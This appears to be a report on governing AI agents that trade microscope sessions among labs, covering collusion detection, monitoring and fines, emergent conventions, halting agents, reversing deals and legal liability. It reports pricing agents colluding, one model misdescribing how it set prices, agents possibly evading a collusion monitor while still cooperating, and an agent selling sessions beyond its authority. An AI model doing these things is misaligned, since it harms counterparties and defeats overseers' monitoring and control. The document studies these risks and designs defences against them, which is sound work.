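An auditor could read every bid C's agent made and find nothing odd, because the arrangement shows up only when C's absences are compared with those of A and B. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if agents coordinate only in how their bids move together, a test of one agent's bids cannot detect it, however much data the auditor has.

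Comparing agents' bids can reveal collusion, but honest agents may also bid alike because they react to the same news and some run on the same model. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend counting the independent decision-makers in a market. If labs A and B rent the same agent with the same settings, the auction may have fewer than three independent decision-makers, and the manager should know this before treating similar bids as evidence of collusion.

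Reading the agents' written reasoning is of limited help in detecting collusion. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared nine language models in markets with two and three sellers. The model that colluded most gave a misleading account of how it set prices, but it described its cooperative intentions accurately, so a reader might have caught it. The model whose account best matched its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level, so honest reasoning does not guarantee competitive prices.

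Checking for retaliation is a better test, if the labs allow replays. The auditor can copy a series of auctions or sales, make one agent compete harder for a single round, and watch how the others respond. If they punish that agent for a few rounds and then return to the old prices, something is holding those prices in place. If they don't react, the prices may have a cause other than collusion.

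### Rules that reduce collusion

Garra tested three remedies on the pricing agents, with seven runs of each, and measured them with an index:

index = (average price − competitive price) ÷ (monopoly price − competitive price)

The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. With no remedy, agents given the first version of the instructions charged an average of 1.730. The competitive price was 1.473 and the monopoly price was 1.925, so the index was (1.730 − 1.473) ÷ (1.925 − 1.473) = 0.569.

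Warning the agents in their instructions that someone was monitoring the market reduced the index to 0.242. A penalty reduced it to 0.080. The penalty grew with a seller's accumulated overcharging and with the chance that a regulator would notice, and the agents saw only their reduced profits. Adding a third seller with random prices pushed the others' prices below the competitive level for three sellers. Prices that low aren't necessarily ideal, and an extra seller also adds ordinary competition, so the drop doesn't come only from reduced collusion. Because there were so few runs of one model, the ranking of the measures matters more than the exact figures.

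The group that ran the electricity-reserve experiment also found that enforced rules reduced collusion more than a written ban did. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents decide how much of two products to make. The agents could collude by each taking one product. Without rules, half of the 90 runs ended in severe collusion. A ban written into the agents' instructions made no reliable difference. Under a public set of rules with monitoring and fines, severe collusion fell to 5.6 percent of runs.

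A program watched for sudden moves in the same direction, unusually similar quantities, and products that one firm dominated. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35, 75 and 100 percent of a round's profit. It could also suspend a firm. Firms that went back to competing earned credits that reduced later fines.

The program punished agents for dominating a product, and the researchers scored collusion with the same kind of measure, so the agents may have learned to avoid that pattern while still cooperating. Even so, 24 percent of runs showed strong or severe collusion. The evidence on written bans is mixed. Garra's warning helped somewhat, and Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions not to collude. A ban takes only one sentence to write, so the labs should include it, but they shouldn't rely on it.

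At the microscope, the easiest remedy is a minimum price. If the facility sets it at 400 credits and C stays out, A and B pay 400 each, and the facility loses 200 credits instead of 1,000. Every lab can still safely bid its true value. But a session stays empty in any week when too few labs value it at 400 or more.

The facility can also keep the sealed bids from the labs and show them only to the auditor. A lab that can't see the bids has more trouble checking that its partners kept their word. This fits Keppo and colleagues' finding that prices were lower when one agent had less data. Allowing agents to talk only through the booking system would at least leave a record of any price floors. And the facility could admit more bidders, including outside labs.

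Fines need more care, because a pattern in the bids can have an innocent cause. The manager should warn the labs and hear their explanations before fining them. It may also help to waive the penalty for the first lab that reports an arrangement, as competition authorities do for cartel members.

### How competition law treats coordination without an agreement

The law mostly looks for an agreement. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026), guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, describes four routes to collusion through software:

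- Rivals agree on prices and use software to carry out the plan, as two poster sellers on Amazon did in a 2016 case.
- Rivals pass confidential data through a shared supplier of pricing software.
- Their programs react to each other so predictably that competition weakens.
- Advanced systems learn to coordinate although no person intended it.

An agreement on prices is illegal, and passing data through a supplier can be illegal even if the rivals never speak to each other. Coordination that involves neither is harder to challenge under the law, because the main British prohibition requires an agreement or a "concerted practice", which roughly means that businesses knowingly cooperate instead of competing. But the Competition and Markets Authority may be able to impose remedies after a market investigation without proving that the businesses had any understanding with each other.

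American prosecutors also need to prove an agreement. Daniel Glad discussed where criminal liability begins in *Old Crime, New Code*, a May 2026 speech for the US Justice Department. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Remarks Provide DOJ Viewpoint on Algorithmic Collusion and Possible Criminal Liability*, one sign of a crime would be an understanding among competitors that their private data will set each other's prices. Mondaq's *Old Crime, New Code* adds that the burden of proof is the same as for an ordinary cartel. Fish and colleagues quote Glad's warning to companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

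No court has yet tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms, according to A&O Shearman's *U.S. DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools*, and a 2015 case ended in a plea deal. The U.S. Department of Justice has relied on civil cases instead. Mondaq's *Collusion by Code* reports that the department's November 2025 settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, bars the company from using real-time, granular pricing data.

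The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that several investigations are under way in the European Union but none has led to an infringement decision. According to TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*, the UK's CMA began investigating in March 2026 whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott shared sensitive information through a tool run by the data company CoStar. These cases concern shared data, but the law largely doesn't cover programs that learn to keep prices high by watching public prices.

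If the three labs are separate companies, an arrangement for C to stay out is probably illegal bid rigging. If they belong to one university, competition law probably doesn't apply to their bids for its microscope. The facility should therefore write its own ban and decide whether the ban also covers coordination that no one arranged.

### Terms that have no author

Agents can also settle on terms that nobody wanted without colluding. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. Two randomly paired agents each pick a letter from the same list of ten. Both gain points if the letters match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings and doesn't know that it belongs to a group.

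Every group still settled on a single letter, which took about 15 rounds with three of the four models tested. Any letter would have served equally well, yet groups settled on some much more often than others. With two of the models, new agents already favoured certain letters. With the other two, Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new agents showed no significant preference, but their groups did.

A simpler game with only two letters, M and Q, helps to explain this. Agents almost always kept a letter that had just matched and dropped one that hadn't. After two meetings, they began to treat the letters differently. With one history, an agent chose M 85 percent of the time, but when M and Q were swapped in that history, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Over many meetings, such small biases determine which letter the agents settle on.

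An auditor who tests each agent without any history would therefore find no bias. Testing the agents with invented histories, and then with the letters in those histories swapped, might reveal the bias before the group settles on a convention. The researchers also found that a large enough minority that always uses another letter can convert the whole group. A lab that runs many agents might be able to set everyone's conventions in the same way.

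Baronchelli draws a political conclusion from such results, using Thomas Hobbes's idea that whoever authorises a representative is the author of what the representative agrees to. Lab A is therefore the author of its agent's deals. But nobody authorised the going prices and standard terms that develop across everyone's deals, even though these limit what each agent can obtain. The agents he had written about in August, which organised themselves inside a test environment, had a single owner.

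A term isn't bad just because nobody chose it. Human markets have always produced such terms, including the going rate for a plumber, and people in naming experiments also converge without any central authority. A going rate may even protect lab C, whose agent might get a worse price if it had to bargain without one. The naming game doesn't show that such terms cause harm, since every letter was equally useful.

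Agents differ from people in ways that matter to a supervisor. They can settle on a term within minutes, and copies of one model may all favor the same terms. The people they represent see only the finished deals, whereas a plumber who dislikes a custom can notice it forming and complain. Baronchelli's test is whether someone harmed by such an outcome can reach a person with the authority to put it right. This seems more useful than looking for someone who chose the term.

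Once a month, a program could search the microscope's log for terms that appear in most deals but in no mandate or facility rule. For instance, operator time might always trade at 40 credits an hour, or offers might always lapse after a minute. The manager would then show the list to the labs and the visitor, who could adopt, change or ban each term and set a date to reconsider it. They would probably keep the one-minute limit for offers between agents and give anyone who answers by hand two days.

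## Stopping agents, undoing commitments and settling responsibility

The labs can wait until their monthly review to fix a bad convention, but some faults get worse by the minute. Suppose the supplier of lab A's agent updates the agent's model, and the agent starts selling sessions that lab A needs. By the time a scientist notices, one buyer has promised part of a session to somebody else and another has booked an operator. Lab A and the facility manager have to stop the agent from selling more sessions and then deal with the promises it has already made.

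### The order of action

1. *Pause new commitments.* The booking system stops accepting forms from lab A's agent. If the manager can't tell which agent is at fault, or the other labs use the same model, the pause covers everyone. Payments, refunds, releases and work already promised still go through.
2. *Revoke the agent's authority.* Lab A cancels the credentials of the agent and of any helpers it started. The pause covers only the facility's booking system, and the agent may also have an account at an outside computing centre.
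3. *Tell the counterparties.* Everyone with an open deal learns which commitments are in doubt and when to expect an answer.
4. *Trace the dependent commitments.* The manager follows the links in the record from each doubtful deal to whatever relies on it.
5. *Undo or compensate.* The labs reverse what they still can and pay for the rest.
6. *Restart under changed limits.* Lab A issues a new mandate and new credentials, and a person approves every deal until the agent has made, say, 20 good ones.

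The pause comes first because tracing takes time, and at 120 commitments a day, each hour of delay adds about five more to trace. Notice comes before tracing because a buyer who hasn't heard about the problem will keep making plans around the session. Early notice also matters legally because a principal can remain bound by agreements a dismissed human agent makes with someone who had no way of knowing about the dismissal, and a court might treat software the same way.

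Lab A should also save the agent's messages and settings before it changes anything, since an auditor may want to replay the incident.

### Why switching off an agent doesn't cancel its promises

The agent made its promises on lab A's behalf, so lab A still owes the session after shutting the agent down, just as a firm still owes payment for what a purchasing clerk ordered before resigning.

Switching the agent off can cause new violations. If the agent was due to transfer Wednesday's session on Tuesday and nobody else knows about it, lab A will break a valid promise. When the agent is switched off, somebody at the lab should therefore work through the open commitments listed in the booking system, starting with those due that day.

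### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

Stock and futures exchanges have the most experience of stopping automated deals. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), by staff of the US derivatives and securities regulators, describes an automated program for selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The program based its pace on others' trading volume, regardless of price. Fast-trading firms raised that volume by passing contracts back and forth among themselves, so the program sold faster.

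In 13 minutes it sold about 35,000 contracts. By 2:45:28 p.m. the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the level at the start of the day. At that moment a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

During the pause, participants couldn't trade but could still enter, change or cancel orders, according to CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange. Buyers therefore had time to return before the next wave of selling used up the few orders left. Misunderstood Finance's *SEC-CFTC Issues Report on May 6, 2010* (2010) reprints the regulators' explanation that a pause lets people reconsider their strategies and lets programs reset their parameters. CME Group has an interest in praising its own safeguard, and a single episode can't show what would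 have happened without it. But the regulators reached the same conclusion, and the recovery began almost at once.

The pause covered only one market. Individual shares kept falling on other exchanges, and some sold for a penny because the only buy orders left for them were *stub quotes*, token prices that dealers post to meet their duty to quote. Market-wide circuit breakers existed, but the fall wasn't large enough to trigger them.

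Many firms had also set their own programs to withdraw when the market looked strange. One firm withdrawing has little effect, but so many withdrew together that hardly anyone was left to trade with. The labs could make the same mistake if each told its agent to withdraw at the first sign of trouble, because an agent that stayed might find only absurd offers. Pausing everyone at once avoids this. After the crash, the regulators approved a trial rule that stopped trading in a share for five minutes on every US market if its price changed by 10 percent within five minutes.

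### What a halt across platforms would need

Suppose the three labs' agents also buy image processing on two outside platforms. If they were halted only at the microscope, they could keep buying processing for images that may never be taken.

To stop all three markets together, the platforms would need a common trigger, such as a price that doubles within ten minutes without a completed sale. Somebody would have to monitor activity on every platform to detect it, though they might need only counts and price ranges. The platforms would also need to sign their halt messages so that a lab couldn't fake one just as a rival was about to win a session.

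As with spending limits, software outside the agents would have to enforce the halt. The platforms would also need a shared rule for offers in transit, such as counting an acceptance only if it arrived before the halt. They would need reasonably accurate clocks to apply it. Common regulators can impose such rules on American exchanges, but agent platforms often have no common authority and would have to agree on the rules by contract.

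The right length for a pause is harder to judge. Five seconds was enough in 2010 because traders and their programs were already watching the market. The visiting scientist reads email once a day and wouldn't notice an hour-long pause. The platforms could start with a short automatic pause and, if the trigger is still active when it ends, extend it until a person intervenes.

Language-model agents might also resume where they left off after a halt, because the conversation that misled them is still in their context. A halt should therefore cancel every open offer and restart each agent from its mandate, without that conversation.

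### Reversing a sale that others have relied on

Suppose A's agent sold B the four-hour Thursday session for 300 credits, although its credentials didn't allow it to sell sessions. The booking system should have rejected the form but accepted it. Under the facility's rules, a sale without authority is void, so the labs treat it as if it had never happened. B had promised half the session to the visiting scientist, and other bookings followed.

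| Commitment | What happens if A's sale is void |
|---|---|
| A gives B the Thursday session for 300 credits | It falls. A gets the session back and returns the 300 credits |
| B gives the visitor two of the four hours | It expires if it was conditional on B having the session. Otherwise B still owes the visitor two hours |
| An operator works for the visitor during those two hours | It expires if the visitor has no session, and the operator is free again |
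| The facility's computer processes B's images from the other two hours | It expires, because there will be no images |
| C sells A another session, which A paid for with B's 300 credits | It stands. A has to find the refund elsewhere |

The visitor's position depends on how B worded its promise. B's agent had authority to make the promise, so the fault in A's sale doesn't void it. If the promise was unconditional, B has to find another two hours or compensate the visitor, and can then try to recover the cost from A. An agent that resells something should make its promise conditional on its own purchase going through, and tell the buyer about the condition.

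C's sale stands because C did nothing wrong and credits are interchangeable. If voiding a sale meant reversing later purchases made with the same credits, as well as returning the session, one void sale could undo half the week's schedule.

The manager should first block the Thursday session so that no agent can book it again, then contact the visitor, who may already have bought a train ticket. A partial reversal may be better than a complete one. A and B could agree that the visitor keeps two hours while A takes back the other two and returns 150 credits. If the visitor has already used the microscope, nobody can undo that use, and only payment is left to settle.

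The facility needs to settle its rules for undoing commitments before anything goes wrong. After the markets closed on 6 May 2010, the stock exchanges decided to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60 percent away from the last earlier price. Somebody who had bought a share at 59 percent below the earlier price therefore kept it. The SEC told Congress that the cancellations affected 286 securities. Many participants complained that the process wasn't transparent, and the regulators found that doubt about which trades will stand can make people less willing to trade. CME's chairman testified that it cancelled no trades (Duffy, 2010).

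A platform that reverses deals without a clear right to do so may end up in court. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes a Singaporean case about Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange that lost its connection to outside prices. A trading firm's program then offered a preset fallback price, and other customers' accounts automatically traded at it, about 250 times the market rate in the firm's favour. Quoine cancelled the trades, arguing that they were a mistake. The courts rejected that argument because the programs had run exactly as programmed, and they judged the question of mistake by what the programmer knew. A language model doesn't follow fixed instructions in that way, so a court might reason differently about lab A's agent.

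### Paying to leave a deal

An agent may want to leave a contract even when nothing has gone wrong, because it has received a better offer. In the original Contract Net, an agent could cancel a job that another had half finished. This was acceptable because all the machines served one goal, but rival labs would object. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, propose that each contract set a penalty that either side can pay the other to withdraw, after which it owes nothing more. The size of the penalty determines how firm the commitment is, from none at zero to binding in practice when the penalty is very high.

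Suppose A has validly sold B a session for 300 credits, and lab C then offers A 550 for it. A would gain 250 by breaking the deal. Having to pay B a penalty of 200 doesn't deter A, because it still comes out 50 ahead. B values the session at 700, so it loses a gain of 400 and is still 200 worse off after receiving the penalty. Together, A and B are 150 credits worse off.

A penalty of 400, equal to B's loss, would keep A in the deal. A would then leave only if somebody offered more than 700 credits, which is more than the session is worth to B.

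| Penalty | C offers 550 | C offers 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | A leaves and gains 50; B is 200 worse off | A leaves and gains 400; B is 200 worse off |
| 400 | A stays | A leaves and gains 200; B is no worse off |
| 700 | A stays | A stays, although C would pay more than the session is worth to B |

Finding B's loss is the hard part because B's value is private and B has a reason to exaggerate it, which leads to the last row of the table. The loss can also change. If B could buy an equally good session elsewhere for 500 credits, it would lose only 200, and the smaller penalty would be enough. If B has promised half the session to the visitor, its loss includes whatever it owes the visitor.

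With a penalty, nobody has to check Lab A's reason for withdrawing. The contract could instead list every event that would release a party, but Sandholm and Lesser object that nobody can foresee all such events, the list becomes unmanageable, and sometimes only one side can observe the event and may lie about it. Lab A, for example, could always claim that its sample had spoiled.

Penalties give each party a reason to wait for the other to leave first. Suppose A suspects that B also wants to leave. If A breaks the deal now, it gains 50. If it waits and B leaves first, A collects 200 from B and sells to C for 250 more than B was paying, a gain of 450. If the chance of this is 50 percent, waiting is worth 225 on average, even if A loses C's offer when B stays. B may be reasoning the same way, so the two labs can end up keeping a deal that neither wants. Sandholm and Lesser prove that contracts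 with such penalties can still leave both parties better off on average than fully binding ones, and can make some deals possible that neither side would otherwise risk. Their model has two parties whose outside offers are independent, and it leaves out people like the visitor, who rely on the deal but are not party to it.

*Leveled commitment contracts with myopic and strategic agents* reports later simulations in which low but nonzero penalties worked best in every setting. This need not conflict with a penalty of 400, because the simulations measured the total gain across many contracts, where low penalties let agents leave poor early deals for better ones. The labs could apply both findings by raising the penalty as the session approaches, perhaps from 20 credits a week ahead to B's full loss on the last day, when B can no longer find a replacement.

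### Whom the deal binds

If A refuses either to hand over the session or to pay, B may ask a court whether A's agent could bind A at all. Under agency law, which deals with people who make contracts for others, a human agent can bind a principal through *actual authority*, which the principal gave, or *apparent authority*, which the principal led the other side to believe the agent had. But the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, describes agency as a relationship between one person and "another person", which excludes software.

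Gilbert + Tobin compares two ways around this that legal scholars have suggested. Lauren Scholz would treat the software as a *constructive agent*, applying agency rules without making it a person. A court might then have to work out what the program knew or intended, for example when one side claims a mistake. A scholar named Oliver would instead treat anyone who deploys such a program as making an open offer to contract on whatever terms it negotiates. This avoids that question, but it comes close to giving the program unlimited authority to bind whoever deploys it.

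In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that applying agency law directly is a poor way to manage software. They instead use agency law as a list of problems to prevent, such as agents that exceed their authority or serve someone else, and look for engineering solutions. The interface through which an agent reaches a shop or booking system can refuse requests outside the agent's permissions, which is more dependable than threatening the agent with a lawsuit. They also want agents to explain their actions in ways that help users prevent or reverse them. These measures would reduce disputes, but a court would still need a rule for those that remain.

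American statutes have accepted contracts between machines for years. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 is a model that nearly every state has adopted. Its section 14, as it appears in Minnesota Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, has three rules:

- Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did or the terms they reached.
- An electronic agent and an individual can also form one.
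- Other law determines the terms.

Lab A therefore can't get out of a sale merely because nobody read the exchange. Section 14 doesn't settle whether A can get out of one because its agent made a mistake. The third rule leaves that question to ordinary contract law.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) went further in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that has no force until a country enacts it. Under article 7, a system's actions count as those of whoever the parties have agreed on or, if they haven't agreed on anyone, the person who uses the system to take those actions. UNCITRAL's (2025) guide lists factors that help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A surprising result alone does not change whose action it is.

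Article 8, which countries may leave out, makes an exception for surprises. The other side can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. Gilbert + Tobin describes a man who got a General Motors dealer's chatbot to accept one dollar for a new car. Any buyer would know that the dealer hadn't expected that, so article 8 would probably protect the dealer. Lab A would have a weaker case if its agent sold a session for 240 credits instead of 300, because B could reasonably think that A was in a hurry. And if the provider had warned A about such errors, A could have expected them. Gilbert + Tobin objects that what is reasonable is especially uncertain with AI, because people should expect it to do unexpected things.

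The parties can replace article 8 with their own rule, and UNCITRAL's guide mentions trading platforms that reverse erroneous deals. The labs could agree, for instance, that any sale at less than half the week's average price is void if the seller objects within an hour.

If the three labs belong to one university, contract law probably doesn't govern the deals between them, because the university can't make a contract with itself. The facility's own rules then have to determine when a deal can be undone and who is responsible for it.

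### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company may also have to pay for wrong information its software gives someone, whether or not that information formed a contract. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death when Air Canada's chatbot wrongly stated that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The airline refused the refund. In 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, roughly the difference between the regular and bereavement fares, according to Mondaq's *Airline Ordered to Compensate a B.C. Man*. The tribunal found that Air Canada had a duty of care to people who used the chatbot and hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate.

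The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The Canadian lawyer Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental step from earlier law on preprogrammed tools. The decision is a small-claims ruling that doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information and didn't bargain. The ruling would help B if A's agent had wrongly assured B that the session was free to sell, but it doesn't decide how to share a loss among several companies.

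### Who should bear the loss

In the void sale on Thursday, B gets its 300 credits back but has lost a session worth 700, so it is 400 worse off. Three parties contributed to this loss. Lab A let an updated agent trade without testing it, the provider's update made the agent sell sessions, and the facility's booking system accepted a form it should have rejected.

The case for making the principal pay is that lab A chose to use the agent, set its limits and would have kept the profit from a good deal. B also dealt with A, and holding A responsible means B doesn't have to investigate how A's software works. UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of what its automated system does, and the DRCF, the British regulators' forum, holds that an agent's autonomy doesn't reduce an organisation's responsibility to obey the law. But lab A can't inspect the model, and a consumer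 who uses an agent to sell a bicycle can do even less to check it.

The provider is the only party that can correct the model for all its customers at once, and it may see the same error in thousands of deals. If it never has to pay for losses, it has less reason to test an update carefully. It may also have interests of its own. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, call providers, platforms and advertisers "shadow principals" when they influence an agent in ways its user can't see. They don't discuss who should pay, but it seems unfair to charge a user for an influence that somebody else hid. But the provider didn't write lab A's mandate. If it had to cover every loss, careless users would have little reason to set limits, and the provider might refuse to let its agents make large deals.

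The platform can often prevent a loss at the lowest cost. The facility's booking system receives forms from every lab, and a simple check there would have stopped the sale. A platform can also hold payments until both sides deliver, and spread the cost of failures over all its users. But it doesn't have the labs' reserve values, so it can't tell a bad bargain from a good one. If it had to pay for bad bargains, it would probably reject unusual deals or demand to see private mandates.

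The law hasn't settled who is responsible for an agent's actions. UNCITRAL's model law leaves open any claim a user has against a provider, and the US bill S. 5051 doesn't settle who pays when an agent exceeds its authority. The DRCF warns that when errors pass from one agent to another, it may be hard to establish who was responsible.

Who pays the victim and who finally bears the cost are separate questions. Lab A should pay B the 400 credits at once, because A's agent made the promise and B shouldn't have to wait for an audit. A can then recover part of it from the others under shares they agreed in advance. If the facility covers a quarter for a failed check and the provider a quarter for a faulty update, A gets back 200 credits and bears the other 200. The provider's share is the hardest to secure, because its standard terms may exclude such claims. A university can negotiate those terms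 before it buys, but a person selling a bicycle usually can't, so legislation would make the most difference in cases like the seller's.

Some losses will be nobody's fault. If these average 400 credits a week, a levy of two-thirds of a credit on each of the week's 600 commitments would cover them.
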